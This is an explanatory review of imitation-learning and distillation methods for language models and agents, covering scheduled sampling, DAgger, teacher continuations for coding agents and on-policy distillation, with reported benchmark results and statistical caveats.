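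The results were mixed. In Duckworth and colleagues' tests, average BLEU on a dialogue task rose from 14.1 to at most 14.7 in most settings, image generation improved clearly, and translation scores fell slightly, from 28.7 to 28.6. They suggest that translations may be too short to benefit. Mihaylova and Martins also tried translation and did not quite match teacher forcing. Two later variants changed which tokens are replaced but kept the same training target. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) bases the choice on a token's position in the sentence, and *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) bases it on the model's confidence.

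### What survives

There is no public sign that any major language model of 2025 or 2026 was trained with token-level scheduled sampling. Developers keep many details of training secret, but *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls teacher forcing "the implicit standard" for transformer language models.

Researchers still try scheduled sampling when fine-tuning existing models. Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Through Generation*, used a version of it on Llama 2 models and raised average accuracy on eight question-answering tasks from 76.6% to 79.7% in one comparison. They also changed the loss and the output layer, so the gain can't be credited to scheduled sampling. Fahes and colleagues provide a cleaner test on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Scheduled sampling raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from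 44.7% to 46.4%, but differences on three other benchmarks were within the variation between runs.

The paper's own method did better, scoring 49.3% on the same mathematics problems. It blends the real token with the model's predicted probabilities for that position, rather than replacing the token. Extra passes bring the predictions closer to what the model would write by itself, but they eventually made the results worse. If the benefit came from practice with the model's own output, more realistic output should have helped.

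The original method has found more use in simulation. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes a model that predicts a reactor's state step by step. During training, the model's own prediction replaces the latest state up to half the time, but the target is still the true next state. A fixed target makes more sense here than in text because it teaches the model to return to the true course after a small numerical error. *AURAL* (2026) uses the two-pass version in a speech model and also backpropagates through the sampled inputs, which Bengio and colleagues had left for later work.

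Other methods keep the model's own output but replace the fixed target. *SOAR* (2026) runs an image generator from its own imperfect intermediate states and trains it on the correction each state needs. For language models, *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) names on-policy distillation as a way to reduce exposure bias. In on-policy distillation, the teacher model provides the target, so the target after "She drank some" can be "water".

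## Does it help when a teacher corrects the student's own runs?

In most experiments, students improve more when a teacher corrects their own runs than when they only copy the teacher's runs. But the gains are often just a few percentage points, and the students are small models with stronger teachers. The method goes back to DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues tested on video games and handwriting recognition.

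### How DAgger works

Training proceeds in rounds, each with four steps:

1. Run the task. At each step, the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the student acts otherwise, where $i$ is the number of the round.
2. In every state the run visits, record what the teacher would do, whichever of them acted.
3. Add these pairs of states and teacher actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new student on the whole collection.

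$\beta$ is usually 1 in the first round, so that round is ordinary cloning. It then falls towards 0 over later rounds or, in the simplest version, drops to 0 in the second round. After the last round, the developer keeps the student that did best in validation.

Suppose the student in the discount example edits the leftover file at turn 5. The teacher's label for that turn is to edit the file in use, but the student's edit goes ahead. At turn 6 the repository contains the wrong edit, so the teacher's label might be to undo it. The next student trains on both labels.

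Ross and colleagues prove a guarantee by treating the rounds as a repeated game. In round $i$ the learner picks a policy $\pi_i$, and its loss $\ell_i$ is how much it disagrees with the teacher in the states that $\pi_i$ itself visits. A training method has "no regret" if, as the number of rounds $N$ grows, its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\frac{\ell_1(\pi_1) + \cdots + \ell_N(\pi_N)}{N} \;-\; \min_{\pi}\, \frac{\ell_1(\pi) + \cdots + \ell_N(\pi)}{N} \;\to\; 0.$$

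Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. At least one of the students must then disagree with the teacher, in the states it visits, about as rarely as the best available policy does on the combined data, a rate written as $\varepsilon_N$.

To get from disagreements to costs, imagine that the student acts for $t$ steps and the teacher finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected cost only if the student disagrees with the teacher at that step. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Adding up over $T$ steps gives

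$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon_N + (\text{a term that shrinks with more rounds}).$$

This bound is linear in $T$ as long as $u$ doesn't grow with $T$, whereas the bound for cloning is quadratic. The value of $u$ stays small if the teacher can quickly get back to the kind of state it would have been in without the mistake. If the teacher can't repair the mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes this bound quadratic too.

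DAgger's advantage is smaller on a pass/fail task. Cloning's bound is already linear there, and $u$, the amount by which one wrong action lowers the teacher's chance of success, is at most 1. If a wrong edit never lowers that chance by more than 10 percentage points, $u$ is 0.1, and DAgger's bound is a tenth of cloning's for the same error rate. But the two error rates may differ, since one is measured on the student's states and the other on the teacher's.

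The guarantee applies only loosely to language models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights and the theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

The original experiments show the kind of problem DAgger was built for. In a kart-racing game, a student that cloned a human driver kept falling off the track, and more laps from the human didn't help because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the student stopped falling off. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the teacher always jumped from a distance and never showed how to get past one from right beside it. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy per letter rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the student's earlier output affects only a small part of its input, the previous letter.

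### AggreVaTe and the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) explain how this could go wrong for a car learning to drive beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. A student that drives off the cliff immediately therefore agrees with the teacher at almost every step.

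In their method, AggreVaTe, the student acts until a random time $t$ and tries one action $a$, then the teacher takes over and finishes the task. The total cost from $t$ onwards, $Q$, measures how bad that action is when the teacher deals with the consequences, and the next student learns to choose actions with a low $Q$. If the teacher needs three extra turns to clean up after an edit to the leftover file, $Q$ rises a little. If the website still calculates discounts incorrectly at the end, $Q$ rises a lot.

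AggreVaTe assumes that, after each action, the student will do about as well as the teacher would. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short, narrow road between cliffs that the teacher can drive and the student can't. AggreVaTe would teach the student to take that road even if the student could have taken a longer, safer one. A coding agent might similarly learn to begin an ambitious rewrite that only its teacher could finish.

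Most language-model versions keep the handover from student to teacher but drop $Q$ and train the student to copy what the teacher does after the handover. The student can learn from such a run how to respond at turn 6 to a wrong edit at turn 5, but nothing in the run trains it not to make that edit.

### Handing a coding agent's run to the teacher

Lauffer and colleagues used this handover to train coding agents. Their main student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already trained on 2,000 runs by the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each bug, the software picked a turn between 0 and 30 at random. The student worked until that turn and Claude did the rest, without being told that another model had started. In one run, the student spent 29 turns rereading the same few files looking for the bug. Claude read two more passages, found the cause and then fixed the bug.

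Lauffer and colleagues kept a run only if the final code passed the project's unit tests. They also removed runs in which the agent repeated the same action three times in a row or called a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row. During training they masked the student's turns, so the turns stayed in the context but the model didn't learn to produce them.

They tested the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects.

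| Further training of the 32B student | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 teacher runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 teacher runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs without the repetition filter | 36.4% |
| Corrected runs without masking | 31.8% |

A score of $p$ on $n$ tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 2.2 percentage points here. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 3 points, so the 4-point advantage over training on 3,000 teacher runs is only 1.3 standard errors. Both models attempted the same bugs, so a bug-by-bug comparison would be more precise, but it can't be made from the published totals.

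Differences in test setup can change a score by as much as this advantage. Another model, trained on about 5,000 runs from the same teacher, scored 40.2% in its developers' tests and 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

The evidence for masking is stronger. Removing it lowered the score by 8.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, and almost cancelled the benefit of training. GPT-5, used to sort the failures by cause, attributed 47% of the unmasked model's incorrect patches to not following instructions, compared with 41% for the student before this training and 24% for the best model. One would expect this if training without masking had reinforced the student's old habits. But masking made no difference to a 7-billion-parameter student, which scored 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller test, with or without it.

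The repetition filter seems to matter more for the smaller student, whose score fell from 17% to 11% without it. In the 32B experiment, the filter removed 45 runs, under 4% of the total, and the 3.6-point drop without it could be chance. All the removed runs had passed the unit tests, because an agent can get stuck in a loop on an easy bug and still fix it. Training on such a run rewards the same action dozens of times.

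Lauffer and colleagues also trained students only on their own successful runs, with both filters in place. This barely helped the 7B student and made the 32B student much worse. A run that passes the tests is therefore not necessarily good training data.

### A teacher label at every turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. At every turn, software chose at random whether the student or the teacher would act, and the teacher labelled the turn either way. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised for code. They also tested a version with a single handover from student to teacher, in which the teacher still labelled every turn. These are the results on the 466 SWE-bench Verified bugs that their software could run.

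| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single handover, teacher labels | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing, teacher labels | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The trained students' scores have standard errors of about 2 points, or nearer 1.5 for reinforcement learning (RL). At 4B, mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points, or 18 bugs. That difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it could plausibly be chance, as could the 4.4-point lead over SFT. Only the 8B student's 6.4-point lead over SFT exceeds two standard errors. The ranking was the same for both students, which adds some support, although they faced the same bugs and had the same teacher. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

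The comparison with RL is weak evidence of what RL could do. Li and colleagues ran RL on 293 tasks, while the other methods used 2,338. RL also had no teacher, and the students could solve only about a tenth of the test bugs at the start.

To check whether mixing reduced covariate shift, Li and colleagues measured how far the 4B student's next-token probabilities were from the teacher's during the student's own runs. They used the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\Vert\, \text{teacher})$, averaged over tokens. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, whereas with mixing it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

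This divergence is more relevant than a distance between embedded histories, because it compares what the two models would do in the same state. But the rise under SFT may be ordinary overfitting, since that student trained on the same 684 runs three times. Low divergence also doesn't guarantee success. The version with a single handover had about the same divergence as turn-by-turn mixing but fixed fewer bugs.

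### Better coverage or more teacher data?

A corrected run gives the student more text written by the teacher, as well as practice in states the student reached itself. If only the extra text helped, developers could collect more demonstrations instead.

The experiments by Li and colleagues don't settle whether teacher corrections help. In one comparison, the methods received different amounts of data. SFT used 684 teacher runs that had passed the tests, while mixing used up to 2,560 runs (five rounds of 512) that only had to end with a valid patch. Li and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples. At the largest budget, mixing scored 26% on 100 SWE-bench bugs and SFT scored 19%, but with so few bugs, that difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.

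The students in this study also saw less of their own behaviour than DAgger's original guarantee requires. The guarantee requires the teacher's average share of turns to approach zero, but here that share started at 100% and never fell below 60%. In the last three rounds, the chance that the student would take any given three turns in a row was $0.4^3$, or 6.4%. If the student edited the wrong file at turn 5, the teacher would usually act by turn 6 or 7 and could start repairing the damage. The single-handover version let the student work alone for up to 40 turns, yet it scored 2.5 to 2.8 points lower than mixing. That difference is about one standard error, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if practice with long runs of the student's own mistakes is what helps.

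In a fairer test by Lauffer and colleagues, a student trained on 961 corrected runs and 961 teacher runs fixed 23 more bugs than one trained on 2,000 teacher runs. The amount of teacher text can't explain the result, because the student took the opening turns of the corrected runs and the teacher wrote less of them. Variety might explain it, since two demonstrations of the same repair may be nearly identical, but the teacher can take over two student runs in quite different situations.

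The types of failure don't clearly point to better recovery either. About 18% of runs ended without a submitted patch, both after training on 3,000 teacher runs and after training on the best mixture. GPT-5 judged that half of these runs had got stuck in a loop in the first case and 54% in the second. If the corrections had mainly taught the student to escape from unproductive states, one might expect fewer loops.

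A useful control would be to let the teacher continue its own runs from random turns and mask everything before that point. The training data would have the same format and emphasis on late turns, but none of the student's mistakes. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lauffer and colleagues ran this control.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares corrections with extra demonstrations by what the teacher costs to run. Each experiment began with a student trained to imitate some full teacher runs. The researchers then spent more on the teacher, either for more full runs or for continuations of the student's runs. Unlike Lauffer and colleagues, they kept continuations that failed. The table gives gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

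| Task | Gain over the starting student | Gain over the best teacher-only student | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions requiring Wikipedia searches (HotpotQA) | 1.6 (1.2 to 1.9) | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 4.0 (1.5 to 6.5) | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |
| Command-line tasks | 7.7 (1.8 to 13.7) | 5.4 (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |

The command-line result is the best evidence here that the choice of states matters more than the amount of teacher data. The final student trained on 760 demonstrations and 760 short continuations, while the teacher-only students had up to 15,209 demonstrations, each for a different task. But there were only 70 test tasks, and the interval for the difference nearly reaches zero. The researchers also chose the length of the continuations after seeing the test scores, which biases the result in the method's favor, though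 they chose the best teacher-only student in the same way.

Another comparison in the same paper fits the coverage explanation. The researchers had the teacher continue only student runs that had failed, and they kept only the continuations that succeeded. This cut the training data by about half. With the best cut-off for continuation length, accuracy was within 0.14 points of the result from training on all the continuations. The student apparently didn't need corrections to runs that were already going well.

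### How long should the teacher continue?

Repairing a mistake usually takes several actions, so correcting one turn may not show the student enough. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, a single teacher turn per student run raised accuracy by about 1.1 points on the Wikipedia questions but didn't improve the student on the household or command-line tasks. Three turns were enough for the full 7.7-point gain on the command-line tasks. This isn't a test of DAgger itself, which would collect far more labels, one for every turn of the run.

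The benefit of longer teacher continuations levels off quickly. On the Wikipedia questions, two or three teacher turns worked as well as letting the teacher finish. On the household tasks, five turns scored 1.8 points below full continuations, with an interval from 4.6 points below to 0.9 above. When the teacher continued only failed runs, dropping its last few turns helped slightly. The researchers suspect that the longest continuations come from a teacher that was struggling too.

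*MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on small models that run on a user's own device, reports better tool use when the teacher completed the run than when it corrected one turn. Its explanation is that a bad tool call changes what the environment returns, and advice about later tokens can't show what would have happened after a better call.

The best time for the teacher to take over is less clear. Lauffer and colleagues grouped their corrected runs by the turn at which the teacher took over and trained a student on each group, with an equal number of teacher runs added. The students fixed 31.0% of bugs when the teacher took over by turn 6, 32.4% at turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% later. The researchers conclude that later handovers work better, but the results differ by at most 1.6 points, which is well within the sampling error.

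### Results outside software engineering

The largest gains come from simulated environments. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student act for 5 or 10 turns, then had a 32-billion-parameter teacher continue for up to 5 more. It trained the student on the teacher's turns and repeated the process with the updated student throughout training.

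| Environment | Student before | On-policy distillation | Teacher continuations | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 19.4% | 22.3% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| Crafting items (TextCraft) | 23.0% | 29.5% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Following instructions in a grid (BabyAI) | 38.3% | 43.1% | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| Answering questions by search (SearchQA) | 30.5% | 29.6% | 39.1% | 55.1% |

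These comparisons don't include SFT, which Wang and colleagues tested separately on the science experiments, with GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher. SFT was ahead for the first two passes through the tasks and then stopped improving. The student trained on fresh continuations kept learning and finished 13 points ahead after five passes.

The continuations didn't require much more work from the teacher. Five passes with at most 5 teacher turns each come to at most 25 turns per task, and a single full demonstration could last 30. But the SFT student trained on the same demonstrations in every pass, while the other student always got new text. Some of the second student's advantage may come from the new text rather than from seeing its own mistakes.

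Updating the student's part of the run also seems to help. On a set of logic and mathematics puzzles, Wang and colleagues' method, which refreshes the student openings, got better results than a version of Lauffer and colleagues' method in which all the openings came from the model before training. An outdated opening contains mistakes that the student may no longer make and leaves out new ones. Lauffer and colleagues had named this as a weakness of collecting corrections only once.

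Other researchers have adapted the approach to agents that operate screens. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) masks the student's turns before the handover, as Lauffer and colleagues did, and repeats the process over several rounds. It also adds the student's own successful runs to the training data. Training on such runs alone harmed the 32B coding student. In *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026), the student tries a short sequence of actions and the teacher finds the earliest harmful one, so the method keeps the useful actions before it. The method requires an environment that software can reset, which rules out many real websites.

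### When the teacher can't recover

All these methods depend on the condition behind $u$, that the teacher can still do well after the student's mistakes. Zhao and Yu (2026) tested this in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*. In each run by a 4-billion-parameter student, they found the turn, from the fifth onwards, where the student disagreed most with its 9-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher then made eight attempts to finish the task from that point.

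| Environment | Student finishes from there | Teacher finishes from there | Teacher finishes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 39.9% | 44.2% | 63.1% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 6.1% | 10.2% | 33.5% |
| Science experiments | 18.6% | 27.5% | 32.0% |

Zhao and Yu emphasise that the teacher does better than the student in all three environments, so it can still improve on the student from these states. But the margin is small in two of them, and the teacher does much worse on chores and shopping from these states than from the start of a task. Part of that drop may come from how they chose the states, since strong disagreement is probably more common on harder tasks and fewer turns remain. The last column also comes from a different set of tasks. Still, the teacher finishes only one shopping task in ten from these states, so most of its shopping demonstrations will be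 failed attempts.

Keeping only successful continuations avoids copying those failures, but it skews the data towards easy tasks. In Lauffer and colleagues' first set of bugs, 62% of the corrected runs passed the tests, but in a second, harder set, only 12% did. The filter therefore discarded most of the corrected runs for the bugs where the student most needed help. *LLM4Cov* (2026), which applies staged training of this kind to writing tests for hardware designs, cites evidence that discarding failed runs overrepresents easy cases. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found no clear difference in accuracy between keeping all continuations and keeping only successful ones, on either of the two tasks where the researchers could check success.

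The teacher also has to be better than the student at handling the student's mistakes, and for the strongest models there may be no stronger model to act as teacher. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using human experts, giving the teacher more computation per problem, or giving it hints that the student doesn't see. With hints, a model could correct its own runs. But a repair that relies on a hint may be hard to learn from, because the student won't have the hint when it works alone.

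## When does a teacher's scoring of the student's own output fail?

A teacher's scores fail when the student's mistakes have led to a situation where the teacher would also make mistakes. These scores are used in on-policy distillation, in which the student does the whole task and the teacher only scores what the student wrote. The method takes little compute and works well on mathematics problems with a single written answer. In 2026, several groups found that it can fail for agents, because each mistake changes the context the teacher uses to score the next turn.

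### How the scoring works

The teacher reads the student's output and computes, at every position, the probability it would have given to each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, usually by minimising the reverse KL divergence:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

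Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the student's output, $v$ runs over all possible tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. For an agent, the context also includes replies from tools, but the loss excludes those tokens.

Take the earlier example, in which the student has written "She drank some". Suppose that only three words could come next, with these invented probabilities:

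| Next word | Student | Teacher | Score: ln(teacher ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 60% | 1% | −4.09 |
| water | 30% | 70% | +0.85 |
| tea | 10% | 29% | +1.06 |

The reverse KL is the negative of the average score, with each word weighted by how often the student picks it. Here it is $0.6 \times 4.09 - 0.3 \times 0.85 - 0.1 \times 1.06$, or about 2.10. Many implementations skip the full sum and score only the token the student wrote. If that was "glass", the score is −4.09, and training makes "glass" less probable after "She drank some". Scheduled sampling would have made it more probable.

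### From T5 to Qwen3

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) adapted this idea from imitation learning in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Their students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion. On average, students trained on their own output improved 2.1 times as much on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic as students trained with earlier distillation methods. The default loss was forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's, but they also tested reverse KL and found that the best choice depended on the task. They started with students that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher needs output of adequate quality to score.

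Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) argues that the method needs less compute than SFT or RL. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers scored 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend, the lab estimated that SFT would need about 2 million answers to reach the same score, but it didn't run that training. By this estimate, distillation would take a ninth of the compute if those answers already exist and a thirtieth if the teacher still has to write them. The paper also quotes the Qwen team's comparison of distillation with RL from a similar starting point. RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

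### A score instead of a correction

In DAgger the teacher proposes its own action, whereas here it only scores the student's. This takes little compute, since the teacher can score a whole output in one pass without generating any text. But the developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, so a model that returns only text can't be the teacher.

The student also learns little about actions it never tries, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability. If the discount agent almost never tries to undo its edit to the leftover file, the high probability the teacher gives to undoing it has almost no effect. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trains the student on relevant material first, so that it sometimes produces output the teacher would score highly.

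The teacher also scores each word given everything before it, including any mistakes. In one of the lab's examples, a question asks how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as arithmetic. The teacher, which answers the question correctly when asked directly, gave low scores to the words that began the wrong approach. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. These scores correctly identify where the error began, but they don't teach the student how to recover from it. In the discount example, the teacher might give a low score to the edit at turn 5 and a high score to the useless test at turn 6, because such a test naturally follows such an edit.

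### Teachers that follow the student's mistakes

The teacher is also a language model, so errors in its context can mislead it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this on math problems. The researchers cut a 1.7-billion-parameter student's solutions at several points and had its 4-billion-parameter teacher finish each truncated solution 16 times.

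When the student's solution was correct, the teacher finished it correctly at least 93% of the time, wherever the solution was cut off. When the solution was wrong, on problems the teacher could usually solve alone, the teacher's accuracy fell from 82% with none of the student's text to 29% with seven-eighths of it. Over the same range, the share of the teacher's attempts that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Long context alone can't explain the drop, because the correct solutions were also long, though a correct solution also gives the teacher part of the work already done. About a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher would succeed less than a fifth of the time.

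Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, compared a teacher with the student it was supposed to improve. On competition problems, the teacher scored 61.0% alone and 22.4% when it had to continue from 90% of a student's solution. The student scored 12.5%, so the teacher's lead shrank from 48.5 to 9.9 percentage points. The drop varies a lot between models. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), the teacher's accuracy fell only from 57.8% to 53.7%, averaged over four cutting points.

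A teacher that often fails late in a solution can still be useful. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, distillation from the unmodified teacher raised the student from 12.5% to 31.5%, presumably because many of the teacher's scores were for text the student wrote before going wrong.

### What happens over many turns

*TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy distillation on the household chores in ALFWorld, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. For students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the KL divergence from the teacher rose during training instead of falling, and the success rate dropped to nearly zero. Larger students did learn, but in the runs analyzed by turn, the divergence grew as the task went on.

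They attribute this to errors that accumulate until the student reaches states unfamiliar to the teacher. They acknowledge that a rising divergence could also mean that the student can't imitate the teacher in those states, even if the teacher would act correctly. Zhao and Yu's experiment, in which teachers finished only 10% of shopping tasks from the students' states, is more direct evidence that teachers get worse there.

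The collapse isn't inevitable. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary on-policy distillation, with a similar teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, reached 23.6% on the same chores, compared with 0.3% in the *TCOD* experiments. Details of the training setup must account for much of that gap. The paper also reports a related problem. The teacher assigned lower probability to the student's text with each turn, and another 100 training steps barely helped.

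In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend, with lower KL divergence in later turns. Their teacher had trained on the chores with RL and completed 91% of them. Ordinary distillation took a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 0% to 83%.

A low divergence isn't necessarily good news, though. At later turns of the chores, it was lower in failed runs than in successful ones. Zhou and colleagues explain this by supposing that the context forces a share $\lambda$ of the next-token probability, and that student and teacher agree on this share. They prove that

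$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\Vert\, \text{teacher}) \le (1-\lambda)\, D_{\text{free}},$$

where $D_{\text{free}}$ is their disagreement about the rest. If an agent has repeated the same failed action ten times, both models may expect an eleventh. With $\lambda$ at 90%, the measured divergence is at most a tenth of the underlying disagreement. The teacher's scores then give the student little reason to leave the loop, and *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes how such a loop can reinforce itself during training.

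### Keeping the teacher on familiar ground

TCOD lengthens the runs gradually. In its simpler version, the student takes one or two turns per task at first, and the limit rises by one turn every few training steps. In the other version, the software replays most of a successful teacher run and the student finishes it, taking over earlier in the run as training goes on.

With a 3-billion-parameter student and a teacher trained on the chores, the simpler version of TCOD raised the success rate from 65.7% to 81.4%, and the replay version raised it to 77.9%. With the general 30-billion-parameter teacher, TCOD prevented the 1.7-billion-parameter student from collapsing but improved a 4-billion-parameter student by only about 2 points.

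Guided-OPD, the method of Li, Zheng and colleagues, mixes the two models within a run, as DAgger does. The teacher takes each turn with probability $\beta$, which falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training:

$$\beta = \frac{1 + \cos(\pi\xi)}{2},$$

where $\xi$ is the fraction of that period completed. The loss is reverse KL on the student's turns and forward KL on the teacher's, so that the student learns to cover what the teacher demonstrates.

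Reducing the help over time seems to matter more than the help itself. Averaged over three environments, the 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded 16.1% of the time with ordinary distillation and 19.9% with Guided-OPD, which lowers $\beta$ along a cosine curve. With $\beta$ fixed at 25%, 50% or 75%, the success rates were 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that a student with permanent help never learns to recover alone. But the gain also depends on how $\beta$ declines. A straight-line decline gave 17.0% and an exponential one 15.8%, so some of the cosine curve's advantage may be luck.

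TurnOPD changes how much each turn counts. In ordinary distillation of a 4-billion-parameter student on the chores, the first three turns supplied nearly half of the loss and the deepest third only about 4%. TurnOPD first weights turns by their number of tokens, then moves steadily towards equal weights. In a ten-turn run, a turn with 5% of the tokens would count for 5% at the start of training and 10% at the end. TurnOPD also ends runs early when later turns seem to add little, but keeps them long enough to cover about 80% of successful runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the shorter runs cut training from 4.4 hours to 2.0 without improving accuracy, and the new weights alone raised accuracy from 83.0% to 85.1%.

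In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduce ReOPD, a method that removes the student's earlier turns. The software picks a turn from a recorded teacher run, the student writes its own version of that turn, and the teacher scores it. Training needs no tool calls or other interaction with the environment, so each example takes at most a quarter of the time. The software picks turn $t$ with probability proportional to $0.6^t$, so in long runs the first three turns get 78% of the training.

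Liao and colleagues justify this with a bound on how far the training loss can be from the ideal one, which would compare the student with a perfect teacher on the student's own histories:

$$\sum_t \Big( 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t, \rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho_t}[\epsilon_T(h)] \Big).$$

$\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of histories the student encounters, $d_t$, and the distribution used in training, $\rho_t$. $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the error from using the real teacher on history $h$ instead of a perfect one. Ordinary on-policy distillation makes the first term zero but does not address the second. Replaying the teacher's runs does roughly the reverse, reducing the second term without addressing the first.

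These are some of the results, as percentages. The first six rows are for household chores.

| Method | Student | Teacher's own score | Ordinary distillation | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCOD (simpler version) | 1.7B | 39.6 | 0.3 | 24.1 |
| TCOD (simpler version) | 4B | 39.6 | 36.9 | 39.0 |
| Guided-OPD | 1.7B | 43.6 | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| Guided-OPD | 4B | 43.6 | 31.4 | 37.1 |
| TurnOPD | 1.7B | 90.8 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
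| TurnOPD | 4B | 90.8 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| ReOPD, mathematics with Python | 4B | 55.5 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| ReOPD, questions answered by search | 4B | 40.4 | 40.6 | 40.5 |

Guided-OPD tested its students on 140 chore tasks, so the smaller student's gain of 9.3 points equals 13 tasks, with a standard error of about 5 points. The larger student's gain could easily be due to chance.

TurnOPD gives late turns more weight and ReOPD gives them less, yet both report gains. Teacher quality may explain this. If the teacher can complete 91% of the tasks, its scores on late turns are probably useful. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that TCOD did worse than ordinary distillation with their specialist teacher (80.1% against 83.0% for the smaller student, and 86.5% against 91.8% for the larger).

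In ReOPD, the student never sees its own errors from earlier turns, only those it makes within the current one. It still matched or beat ordinary on-policy distillation, and it scored 57.2% in mathematics, compared with 46.1% for SFT on the teacher's runs. On these tasks, most of the benefit of on-policy distillation seems to come from scoring the student's own text within a turn. That may not hold for long coding tasks, where an agent's earlier actions can still affect its work 20 turns later.

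### Making the teacher competent where the student goes wrong

Developers can also improve the teacher instead of avoiding the states it handles badly. Zhang and colleagues used RL to train a teacher to reach correct answers from partial student solutions. Its accuracy when continuing from the first 90% of a student's solution rose from 22.4% to 47.7%, but its accuracy when solving problems from the start fell from 61.0% to 54.4%. The student it trained scored 35.3%, compared with 31.5% for the original teacher's student and 32.0% for the student of a teacher given the same amount of ordinary RL. The ranking was the same for a second pair of models, but the lead over ordinary RL was only 0.9 points.

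A teacher that had become worse at the task but better at continuing from the student's text taught the student more. This is the best evidence that training a model on its own errors helps only if the source of correction is competent in the states those errors create. Zhang and colleagues ran each comparison once and tested only mathematics.

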